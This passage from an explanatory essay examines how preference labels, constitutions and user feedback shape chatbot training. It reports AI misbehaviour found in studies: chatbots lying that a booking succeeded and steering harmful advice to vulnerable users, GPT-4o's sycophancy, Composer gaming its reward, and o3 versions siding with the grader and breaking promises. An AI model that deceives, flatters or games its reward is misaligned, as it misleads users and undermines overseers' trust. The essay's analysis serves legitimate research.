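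The researchers used the votes to sort participants into two opinion groups. They scored each statement by multiplying the estimated rates of agreement in the two groups, and the cutoff was about 0.72. A statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74 and passes, but one with 95% in one group and 60% in the other scores 0.57 and fails. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* calls the process a kind of majority rule. A statement needs much more than a bare majority to pass, but a minority too small to form one of the two groups still has little protection.

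The researchers merged similar statements so that repetition would not give any idea extra weight, then reworded them as instructions a judge could use. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". About half the ideas in the resulting public version also appeared in Anthropic's own constitution, but the public version placed more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities.

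Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The same people, not the public, supplied the helpfulness labels for both. The two models were about equally capable and helpful, but the one with the public constitution showed less social bias on a standard test. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, the model with the public constitution explained the evidence, while the other declined to answer.

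On political questions, the model with the public constitution gave answers slightly less like those of Americans across the political spectrum. The researchers think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion, in line with its principles on impartiality. People can evidently want a chatbot that doesn't share their opinions, so their votes on how an AI should behave record something different from their choices between two answers on abortion or taxes.

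In Coyne's terms, a representative group can give the principles it writes some authority, and the judge then extends that group's judgment instead of the designers'. But participants in Huang and colleagues' study voted on each statement separately. Someone could agree that a chatbot should be as helpful as possible and that it shouldn't act as if it were giving professional advice, without having any view on whether the nurse should see the survival rate. Huang and colleagues say they left such trade-offs "up to the model" and did not directly measure how well it followed the principles.

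## Feedback from users compared with labels from paid raters

Paid raters and AI judges mostly assess answers to other people's requests. A company with a chatbot or a coding tool can also learn from the people who made the requests, through the feedback buttons they press and what they do next. These users follow no guideline, so their feedback might seem to show directly the preferences that paid labels only approximate.

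### What users leave behind and how developers train on it

A thumbs up or thumbs down rates one response without comparing it to another, so a developer can't use it directly in the Bradley–Terry formula. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta instead trained a classifier to predict the probability that a user would leave a heart reaction. The training data were a million responses from the Meta AI chatbot, each labelled 1 if the user had left a heart and 0 if not. Meta used the predicted probability as one reward, alongside separate helpfulness and safety scores based on annotators' comparisons. Users leave a heart on only about 0.1% of responses, so a 0 usually means that the user didn't react, not that they disliked the response.

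Votes between two responses fit the formula directly. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. OpenAI also collects side-by-side choices when it tests new versions on a small number of ChatGPT users.

A user's next message can also serve as feedback. Liu, Zhang and Choi (*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, 2025) annotated 109 conversations and found that at later turns more than half of users' messages gave feedback on the previous response, usually by rephrasing the request or pointing out a fault and rarely by praising it. *WildReward* (2026) trains a reward model on such messages. Its researchers first used a language model to sort 10,000 of them into positive, negative and neutral. About 86% of the neutral messages were new requests, so a user moving on is weak evidence of whether the response was good or bad.

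A complaint can also reveal what the user originally wanted. Liu, Zhang and Choi had a stronger model write new answers to requests where users had complained about the first answer, either with or without seeing the complaint. A reward model that saw only the original message preferred the answer written after seeing the complaint 19% of the time, compared with 48% when the reward model also saw the complaint. Training on the revised answers improved a model's performance on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

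Coding tools record whether users accept a suggestion. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source system that counts pressing the Tab key as acceptance. It counts a rejection if the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds, even if the user was still reading.

Han and colleagues warn that continued use, a possible sign of satisfaction, is hard to predict from individual responses. They used it to choose among other signals, such as hearts and thumbs up. If a new user gave hearts to 10 percentage points more of their first-day responses, the odds that they were still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs up. This may only mean that people who like chatbots both react more and come back more.

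Earlier researchers rewarded a chatbot more directly for keeping people talking. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023), outside annotators preferred some of the resulting models to the original. But rewarding replies or long conversations tended to produce more controversial or unfriendly messages, possibly because people answer when provoked. A signal that combined length with joy cut the share of controversial messages from 17% to 8.5%.

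### Who answers, and about what

| | Paid labels | User feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers | People the developer recruited and often screened | Users who choose to react, or everyone whose behavior the product records |
| Whose request | Usually someone else's | Their own |
| Instruction | Often a detailed guideline | A button, or nothing |
| What they judge | Two or more responses to one prompt | Usually a single response |
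| Who decides which responses get a label | The developer | Mostly the users |
| Time horizon | Minutes | Seconds to weeks |

Some projects fall in between. Anthropic's 2022 raters and PRISM's participants received pay, but judged responses to messages they had written themselves.

Self-selection can make a change look popular when most users dislike it. Suppose users leave a heart on 0.1% of responses written in a plain tone. A gushing tone delights 5% of users, who leave a heart on 4% of responses, and slightly annoys the other 95%, who leave none. The overall rate doubles to 0.2%, although most users are worse off. A developer could avoid this by asking a random sample of users for ratings, provided that most of them answered.

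The people who react may also want things that the developer doesn't want to provide. Liu, Zhang and Choi examined Chatbot Arena conversations and found that many of the requests that drew praise were attempts to get around a model's safety training. *WildReward* treats negative feedback on a correct refusal as noise, which is sensible, but the user probably did want an answer. A developer that removes such feedback is correcting users' preferences by a standard, much as it would correct a paid rater who misapplied the guideline.

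### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, because the updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, the company had concluded from early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

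OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published three days later, explains that OpenAI combines several reward signals in training and that the update added one based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. The update also included other changes, such as those to memory and the use of fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

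OpenAI calls this an early assessment, and neither account reports an experiment that removed only the thumbs data. User feedback probably contributed, but the episode doesn't show how much. The first account describes thumbs data as a normal part of training, so the change was presumably to use it as an additional reward.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. (An A/B test gives different users different versions and compares their responses.) Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

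The A/B test protected poorly against this fault because it measured thumbs ratings, among other things. If training on thumbs data makes a model more flattering, users who reward flattery will also rate it higher in the test. The expert testers had another basis for judgment because they knew the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, which explicitly discourages sycophancy.

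Afterward OpenAI said it would treat behavior problems in a model as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised tests for sycophancy, more weight on testers' impressions and an opt-in trial phase for some releases. In the first account it had already said it would revise how it used feedback to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. OpenAI kept using user feedback, but said it was responsible for interpreting that feedback correctly.

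### Training on approval, simulated and real

Williams, Carroll and colleagues had warned of more serious problems the year before in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained chatbots on ratings from users simulated by another language model. They used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which can learn from approval or disapproval of single responses. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and failed. Users couldn't see the failure and rated bad news poorly, so the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

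In another setting, simulated users discussed personal problems with the chatbot, and only 2% of them rewarded harmful advice. The chatbot learned to recognize these users from what it was told about them and gave harmful advice almost only to them. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't detect the change. Filtering bad conversations out of the training data helped in some settings. But in the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying and instead learned to talk users out of their trips.

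The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behavior, so the experiment shows what training on such feedback can do, but not how common the feedback is. Williams and colleagues also explain why paid labels are somewhat safer. A model usually has no information about the paid rater who will score its response, so it can only exploit weaknesses that many raters share, whereas a user's own messages can reveal that user's weaknesses.

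Results with real users have been milder. Han and colleagues tested three versions of Meta's model on at least a million prompts each. In training, the predicted probability that a user would react with a heart had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3, while helpfulness and safety had fixed weights of 0.7 and 0.3.

| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
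|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to about 28 more hearts per 100,000 responses, and the experiment can't show what the users who left no heart thought. Responses became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye for no reason, because it had learned from hearts that partly recorded the end of a pleasant conversation. Users tend to leave a heart as they end a conversation, and in the training data a response containing "bye" was twice as likely to get one.

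In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked at more than 500,000 interactions rated by Claude users. An AI classifier flagged interactions where the chatbot might distort the user's beliefs, make moral judgments for them or take over personal decisions. Users gave these interactions a thumbs up more often than average. But approval was well below average when the conversation showed that the user had acted against their own values on the chatbot's advice or judgment, often with signs of regret.

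Users who had come to believe something false still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they hadn't realized it was false. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some users may want to defer to a chatbot.

A standard reward model, trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless responses, did not noticeably change the rate of replies that took over the user's judgment when it was used to select the highest-scoring response. This suggests that the reward model favored such replies less than users did, though the test used 360 artificial prompts and a noisy AI grader.

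### Whether the taste for agreement belongs to users

If users reward agreement, paid raters might be less inclined to do so. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compared votes from Chatbot Arena with two sets of labels from recruited annotators: Anthropic's 2022 data and Community Alignment, in which annotators from five countries chose among four responses. An AI grader scored how far each response agreed with the user, from strong challenge to explicit validation. The last column of the table leaves out ties.

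| Dataset | Chosen response more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Share choosing the more agreeable response when the two differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2022 data | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Results from two other AI graders also showed that people chose the more agreeable response more often in all three datasets. Anthropic's crowdworkers showed this tendency about as strongly as Chatbot Arena's voters, so it isn't limited to unpaid users. It almost disappeared in Community Alignment.

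Agreement is often the right response. When users made a correct factual claim, people chose the more agreeable response 14 to 15 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one, both in Anthropic's data and on Chatbot Arena. When the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter, the gap was 23 points on Chatbot Arena, 3 in Anthropic's data and −2 in Community Alignment. This could mean that people resist correction more when the problem is their own. But when users were wrong and open to disagreement, Chatbot Arena's voters leaned slightly toward the less agreeable response and Anthropic's crowdworkers toward the more agreeable one, so the evidence for a difference between users and paid raters is weak.

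Bhattacharjee and colleagues think the differences may come from how each project collected its labels, since voters may pick what they personally like while Community Alignment's annotators may think more about values. The datasets also differ in their people and claims, so the cause is uncertain. The study also doesn't include the most useful comparison, which would be with outside raters who have a detailed rule against flattery and might choose quite differently.

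The same researchers found that a developer can introduce a bias toward agreement without any human comparisons. They picked 20 values that seemed likely to have this effect, such as supportiveness, and had an AI model write grading criteria for them. Some of the criteria rewarded validating the user's views. A small model trained on criteria that emphasized these values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for criteria that emphasized the opposite. When the researchers chose values at random, emphasizing them sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

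### User feedback on code

User feedback seems to work better where people can check the result. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its Composer model on what users do with the model's edits. The company can release a new version every five hours. In an A/B test, edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code, and users were 3.13% less likely to send a dissatisfied follow-up.

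Composer also learned to exploit the reward. The developers had been discarding examples in which it issued an invalid command, so it learned to issue one on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The developers noticed both problems and changed the reward. A product can also improve its metrics in harmless ways. Cursor notes that a simple way to raise the acceptance rate of code suggestions is to predict which ones users will accept and show only those, which doesn't improve the suggestions themselves.

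Jackson and colleagues argue that if the reward truly captures what users want, then a higher reward means a better model. That is true, but Composer's exploits show how easily a reward can fail to capture what users want. This failure is easier to notice in code, because a program that crashes will annoy its user however pleasant the model was. The reward can still miss problems, though, since an edit with a security flaw can stay in the code for years if nobody spots it.

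### Is user feedback the true preference data?

Han and colleagues contrast annotators' "proxy preferences", which researchers define, with "authentic signals" from users, but they also describe hearts as only a practical proxy for satisfaction. The contrast is partly right, because users judge answers they needed by their own criteria and often know things that an outsider can't. In the survey by Itzhak and colleagues, 86% of respondents had used a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. They most often said that benchmarks miss how well a model suits their style and way of working.

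But a user's first-person reaction isn't necessarily a preference in Hausman's sense, which ranks alternatives on everything the person considers relevant. A thumbs up doesn't rank the response against anything. Users also tend to give it before they know how the advice turned out, and the Claude ratings suggest that this matters. Paid raters judge within minutes and never learn what happened next, so the timing problem is a reason to ask users again later rather than return to paid raters.

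User feedback also leaves out the interests of other people unless the user considers them. Someone who asks for a retirement toast may give it a thumbs up because the fax machine joke is funny, but the retiree who winces at the joke during the party can't rate it. Sharma and colleagues found that when users left moral judgments to Claude, they most often wanted a verdict on someone in their lives, such as a partner, who doesn't get to rate the answer. Guidelines for paid raters can take such people into account, as InstructGPT's did by instructing raters to consider harm to anyone, not just the user.

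The feedback that could best be described as preference data would come from randomly selected users who chose between two responses after using the results for a while. Chatbot Arena lets users choose between two responses, but its visitors are self-selected and usually vote right away. Whether users keep Composer's edits reflects some experience of the results, but those users never saw an alternative.

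## Whose standards a trained model reflects

Raters, guideline authors and users can all influence the same model. Ouyang and colleagues describe these influences in the InstructGPT paper, under the heading "Who are we aligning to?" The first group is the contractors who wrote and ranked responses, most of whom spoke English and lived in the United States or Southeast Asia. The second is the researchers themselves, and through them OpenAI, because they wrote the instructions and answered raters' questions about edge cases. The third is OpenAI's customers, because the model was trained on their prompts.

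For most of the project, OpenAI picked these customers from a waitlist that had started with its own employees, which skewed the group toward people in the employees' networks. A customer may also want something that its own users don't, such as a chatbot that keeps them on a website for as long as possible. Raters couldn't see where a customer would use a response, so they couldn't allow for this. Ouyang and colleagues don't claim that any of these people are the right source of preferences, and they think no model could match everyone's preferences at once.

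Researchers can know who influenced a trained model without knowing how much influence each party had. Suppose the model won't joke about a retiree's age. The guideline may forbid such jokes, the raters may have disliked them, customers may never have asked for one, or the original language model may rarely have produced any. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to change one influence and keep the others fixed.

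### Separating the influences

The evidence about the effect of prompts is indirect. Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks with written instructions. Those models beat OpenAI's baseline in 30% and 27% of comparisons on customers' prompts, while InstructGPT beat it in 73%. But the gap may not come from the prompts alone, because the public collections also had different answers, and testing on customers' prompts favors a model trained on such prompts.

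An obvious way to test the guideline's influence would be to give two similar groups of raters different instructions, train a model on each group's labels and compare the models. Ouyang and colleagues called for research of this kind in 2022, and Coyne was still asking in 2026 how much instructions affect the way raters approach their task. Röttger and colleagues showed that detailed guidelines change how people label hate speech, but they didn't train chatbots. Other experiments vary the instructions for AI judges. *AIR* (2025), for example, used six prompts, ranging from no guidelines to questions written for each request. Anthropic's comparison of a public constitution with its own comes closest to isolating the effect of the written standard, but an AI judge, rather than human raters, applied both.

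In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to prompts about gender. They trained seven language models on ratings from different groups, using equal amounts of data from each, and had GPT-4o-mini score the models' responses. Models trained on women's ratings were 3.5 percentage points less toxic than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 points higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives', and there was a similar gap between models trained on White and Black raters' ratings.

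These effects are real but fairly small compared with the 24-point reduction in toxicity from training on everyone's ratings. They might be smaller still under a detailed guideline, because raters who apply a clear rule correctly should give the same ratings. The participants had short definitions of terms like toxicity and otherwise used their own judgment.

The same researchers tried five ways of combining ratings when people disagreed:

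| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 24.2 points |
| The average for each response | 22.9 points |
| The majority rating | 15.8 points |
| One person's rating for each response | 14.6 points |
| Only unanimous ratings | 3.9 points |

Raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the responses, so requiring unanimity discards most of the data, which could itself weaken training. But the amount of data can't explain everything, because averaging worked almost as well as keeping every rating, even though it leaves only one rating per response, as picking one person's rating does. Switching from all ratings to the majority's made more than twice as much difference as switching from women's ratings to men's. How ratings are combined, which an engineer might regard as a technical detail, can therefore matter more than who the raters are. However, these results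 depend on what GPT-4o-mini classifies as toxic.

The base model, the language model from which training starts, also influences the standards a trained model reflects. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had reward models score every word or word fragment in their vocabulary as an answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. In earlier work, a reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", while one built on Meta's Llama favored "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

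To isolate the cause, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on Gemma and Llama with the same data and settings. The Llama version ranked words about individual achievement higher, and the Gemma version ranked words about relationships higher. The gap narrowed during training, but largely removing it took about 100,000 comparisons or more. A third base model, Qwen, still differed from the other two after that many. One-word answers are very different from a chatbot's normal output, but the experiment shows that two developers could start with the same labels and end up with different standards.

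*Value Drifts* (2025) found that training on example answers largely determines the values a language model expresses. Later training on widely used preference datasets hardly changed those values, because the chosen and rejected responses expressed similar ones. Pairs whose responses expressed strongly different values did have an effect. The people or AI models that write the example answers may therefore have more influence on a model's values than the raters who compare responses afterward, though InstructGPT's contractors did both jobs.

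### What each of Coyne's models requires

A developer also has to decide which of these influences it wants. The answer depends on whether raters are supposed to extend the designers' judgment, give evidence or exercise authority. Coyne works out what each role requires:

| | Extension | Evidence about facts | Evidence about a community's views | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who should rate | People who judge as the designers would | People with relevant knowledge | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | A random or representative sample |
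| Suitable question | Which response best fits company policy? | Given what you know, is this true? | Would most people find this offensive? | Should the system be able to produce this? |
| How to check the labels | Gold labels and agreement between raters | Agreement between raters | Neither | Neither |
| How to combine them | Usually by taking the majority verdict | Usually by taking the majority verdict | By keeping the percentages | By whatever rule is fair |

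Extension can't be combined with authority, because raters have no independent authority if a developer picks them for agreeing with its staff and overrules them when they disagree. Extension usually conflicts with evidence too, because the standard for extension is what the designers want, while the standard for evidence is the facts or the community's views. The two are compatible if the designers want to follow those facts or views. Evidence and authority are easier to combine, as in a jury. People have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to reach the right answer and because the jurors were chosen at random.

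Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension, along with OpenAI's earlier work on stories and summaries. Anthropic's 2022 assistant counts as evidence because the company let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" and hoped to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd. DeepMind's Sparrow also counts as evidence because its raters had to detect whether a response broke a rule. Coyne's examples of authority are jury learning, in which a developer chooses which groups' raters decide a result and in what proportions, and a training method that gives priority to the groups a model serves worst. Neither example comes from a company's account of training its own chatbot.

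The classification of InstructGPT is open to dispute. Coyne relies on the researchers' statement that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and on how they selected raters. But Ouyang and colleagues also say that they were aligning it to the raters' preferences and, implicitly, to what customers valued. Elsewhere they say that they align to "the inferred user intention". A researcher can be wrong about what a user meant. If a customer asks for a short bio, a rater who has worked in publishing may know that this means two third-person sentences. A researcher who expected a first-person paragraph would then have good reason to listen to the rater, but could never have such a reason if raters only extended the designers' judgment.

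Coyne could reply that the designers only wanted raters to work out what users meant, which is the permitted kind of mixture. In that case, OpenAI should have selected raters for how well they understood users, but its screening mostly tested whether they agreed with researchers. "Extension" describes how OpenAI chose and checked its raters and how it ranked helpfulness against harm, while "evidence" better describes the raters' work when they interpreted a request.

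Mixtures like this can go wrong in three ways. Coyne uses "self-defeat" for a project whose parts work against one another, such as one that tries to measure what a community finds offensive but drops raters who disagree with the designers. In a mild example, Anthropic valued its crowdworkers' own interpretations but discussed hard cases with them on Slack. Fragmentation is the jumble of standards that vague instructions produce. Misattribution occurs when a developer's description of its raters doesn't match what they did, as when a company credits the public with judgments that its own staff controlled.

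### Whose opinions a model's answers resemble

Researchers can also investigate whose standards a model has learned by comparing its answers to opinion questions with those of different groups. In 2023 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues put questions from US opinion polls to language models. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) summarizes their results as showing that the models represented some groups better than others, and that the answers of OpenAI's instruction-trained models were closer to those of the demographic groups its raters came from. This is consistent with the idea that raters' opinions influenced the models, but the comparison can't rule out other causes, such as the models' initial training text.

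Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, applied the idea to seven open reward models, all from 2023. Reward models score answers rather than write them, so Elle had each one score every possible answer to a survey question, converted the scores into percentages, and compared these with each group's real answers. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the closest reward model scored 0.93 for PRISM participants as a whole, and the furthest scored 0.73. Similarity varied more between reward models than between groups. But the order of the groups, from most to least similar, tended to be alike across models, and on the US polls the models matched people from the South with less formal education best.

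The conversion into percentages makes these figures hard to interpret. Suppose 60% of a group answers yes to a question. A reward model that scores "yes" 0.2 points above "no" gives "yes" 55%, and one that scores it 4 points higher gives it 98%. Both favor the majority's answer, but the first looks much more representative. Scores that barely distinguish the answers will also best match whichever group is most evenly divided, so the best-matched group may not be the one whose opinions the model learned.

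*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) found that language models matched opinion in the United States, Canada and Chile better than in Myanmar or Egypt. Using a country's own language to steer the answers improved the match in over 82% of tests. *Population Fidelity* (2026) cites research in which models came close to a population's average answer but missed much of the variation around it. It also cites research in which the groups that models favored varied arbitrarily across models and topics. Work cited in *Speak vs. Know* (2026) found that results also depend heavily on how researchers ask the questions.

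Even if a model's answers reliably match a group's opinions, the model may be following someone else's standards. A guideline author with strong political views might tell raters to reward neutral answers. If the training worked, the model would follow that person's rule without sharing their opinions. Anthropic's experiment with a public constitution had a similar result, since the model's political answers were slightly less like the American public's.

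### When a model follows the scoring system

A trained model may also learn to aim for whatever the scoring system rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models follow what they believe their grader rewards. A grader here is an automated process that scores a model's output, such as a reward model.

Researchers trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set, the grader rewards double quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones. The other set swaps these preferences. If each copy tends to use the style its documents attribute to the grader, the grader influences the model more than the leadership does. The researchers also compared the grader's influence with that of users and of a fictional European law.

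This test was applied to four stages of a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 with no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, whichever party the grader conflicted with. Results changed comparatively little when the conflict didn't involve the grader. The increase in siding with the grader was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

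Another experiment set honesty against finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, but it needed the tool to finish. After learning from documents that the grader rewarded finishing and the leadership wanted honesty, a late version broke the promise 87% of the time. With the roles reversed, it broke the promise 9% of the time. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The late version had broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so their main effect was to make it keep the promise more often when the grader rewarded honesty. In a second test, where the model was under pressure to falsify regulatory reports, beliefs about the grader again affected the late version much more than the early one.

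The models tested were unfinished versions of o3, and most of the tests were coding tasks, where a grader typically runs the code rather than predicting what a rater would choose, so the results are indirect evidence about training on human feedback. But if a chatbot came to treat its reward model in the same way, it would follow the reward model's flaws too. It might adopt an overconfident tone because that scores well, even if it could tell that the guideline author wanted caution. Its behavior would then reflect the raters' preferences or the guideline only where the scores happened to match them.

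### When "aligned with human preferences" is accurate

Researchers often leave these distinctions out. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values, published between 2016 and 2024. Of these, 79% didn't define or describe values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 91% didn't specify whose values a model should follow. Only 29 papers reported how many people had rated responses, though some papers used no human raters.

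The figures are rough. The reviewers found the papers by searching for work that cited four influential ones, including the InstructGPT paper and the 2017 paper on robots and Atari games, so a heavy reliance on preferences is expected. The reviewers also had trouble agreeing on whether a paper defined values: pairs gave the same answer 75% of the time, with a kappa of only 0.22. Still, so many papers name no group that moderate errors wouldn't change the overall finding.

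The phrase "aligned with human preferences" accurately describes how a developer trained a model if the labels record what the raters themselves preferred, the raters can stand for the humans in question, and the model learned those preferences. It would roughly fit a model trained successfully on PRISM if the developer replaced "human preferences" with "the preferences of 1,500 participants". Anthropic's 2022 helpfulness labels come fairly close, because crowdworkers rated their own conversations with little guidance.

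InstructGPT is better described as trained to follow OpenAI's guideline, as applied by about 40 contractors, than the contractors' own preferences. OpenAI wrote the criteria, told raters which to prioritize and chose people who agreed with its researchers. On harmful requests, changing OpenAI's priorities would probably have altered more labels than changing the contractors.

The longer description leaves out the customers and the base model. It also understates the raters' contribution where the guideline was to choose the response they would rather receive. For a model trained with Constitutional AI, an accurate description would also mention an AI judge.

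The usual phrase could instead mean that people prefer the trained model's responses. This can be true whatever the labels recorded, so the evidence for it has to come from people's choices after training. Raters chose the largest InstructGPT model's output over GPT-3's 85% of the time, but they were applying OpenAI's criteria. Votes from users who judge by their own criteria, like those on Chatbot Arena, are more relevant. But even those votes only show which of two models people prefer, and a model can win most comparisons while failing to give many people what they want on a particular subject.

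### Shorthand and responsibility

Researchers can defend the phrase "human preferences" as harmless shorthand. Engineers have used "preference" for the format of comparison data since 2011, and most of them know that raters usually work from instructions. Guideline writers generally try to write down what users want, so for ordinary requests the response that follows the guideline is also the one people prefer. Ouyang and colleagues write about human preferences throughout their paper and explain whose preferences they mean.

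This defense works for a technical paper that gives the details. It is weaker when a paper omits them, as seems to be common among those Smart and colleagues reviewed. It is weakest in public statements, because most readers will take "human preferences" to mean what people in general want. They will be most misled about cases where a guideline overrides what people want, such as refusals, which PRISM's participants tended to rate lower.

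The phrase "human preferences" can also make a developer seem less responsible than it is. According to Coyne, a developer that uses raters to extend its own judgment is fully responsible for the standard. It can share some of that responsibility only if it had good reason not to overrule the raters, because they were experts or represented the public. A company that writes the rules, replaces labels it disagrees with and then credits "human preferences" appears to have shared responsibility that it kept. Coyne compares this to "agency laundering", a term from the ethics of algorithms.

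If the nurse complains that a chatbot wouldn't give her father's survival rate, the company could reply that its model reflects human preferences, which leaves her with nobody to argue with. If it instead says that it told raters to favor answers without survival figures unless the user asks for them, she can object that she did ask or that the rule is bad, and she knows who could change it.

There is little direct evidence that the phrase misleads anyone. In a related case, Smart and colleagues report that the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models to provide access to its archives because the company claimed that Constitutional AI is aligned with values. They say that nobody had independently evaluated the approach. The case suggests that institutions act on such claims, but it doesn't involve the word "preferences", and Anthropic had published its principles.

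A developer that says its model follows the company's own guideline isn't admitting wrongdoing. Coyne thinks companies have a legitimate claim to decide matters of style, such as whether a chatbot sounds excited or neutral, and that keeping control in their hands can be desirable because it makes clear who is responsible for any harm. But for political controversies, such as whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer, Coyne would leave the decision to a representative group of the public. If a company wrote such a rule alone, people could still object that it had no right to make that decision, even if it described its training accurately.
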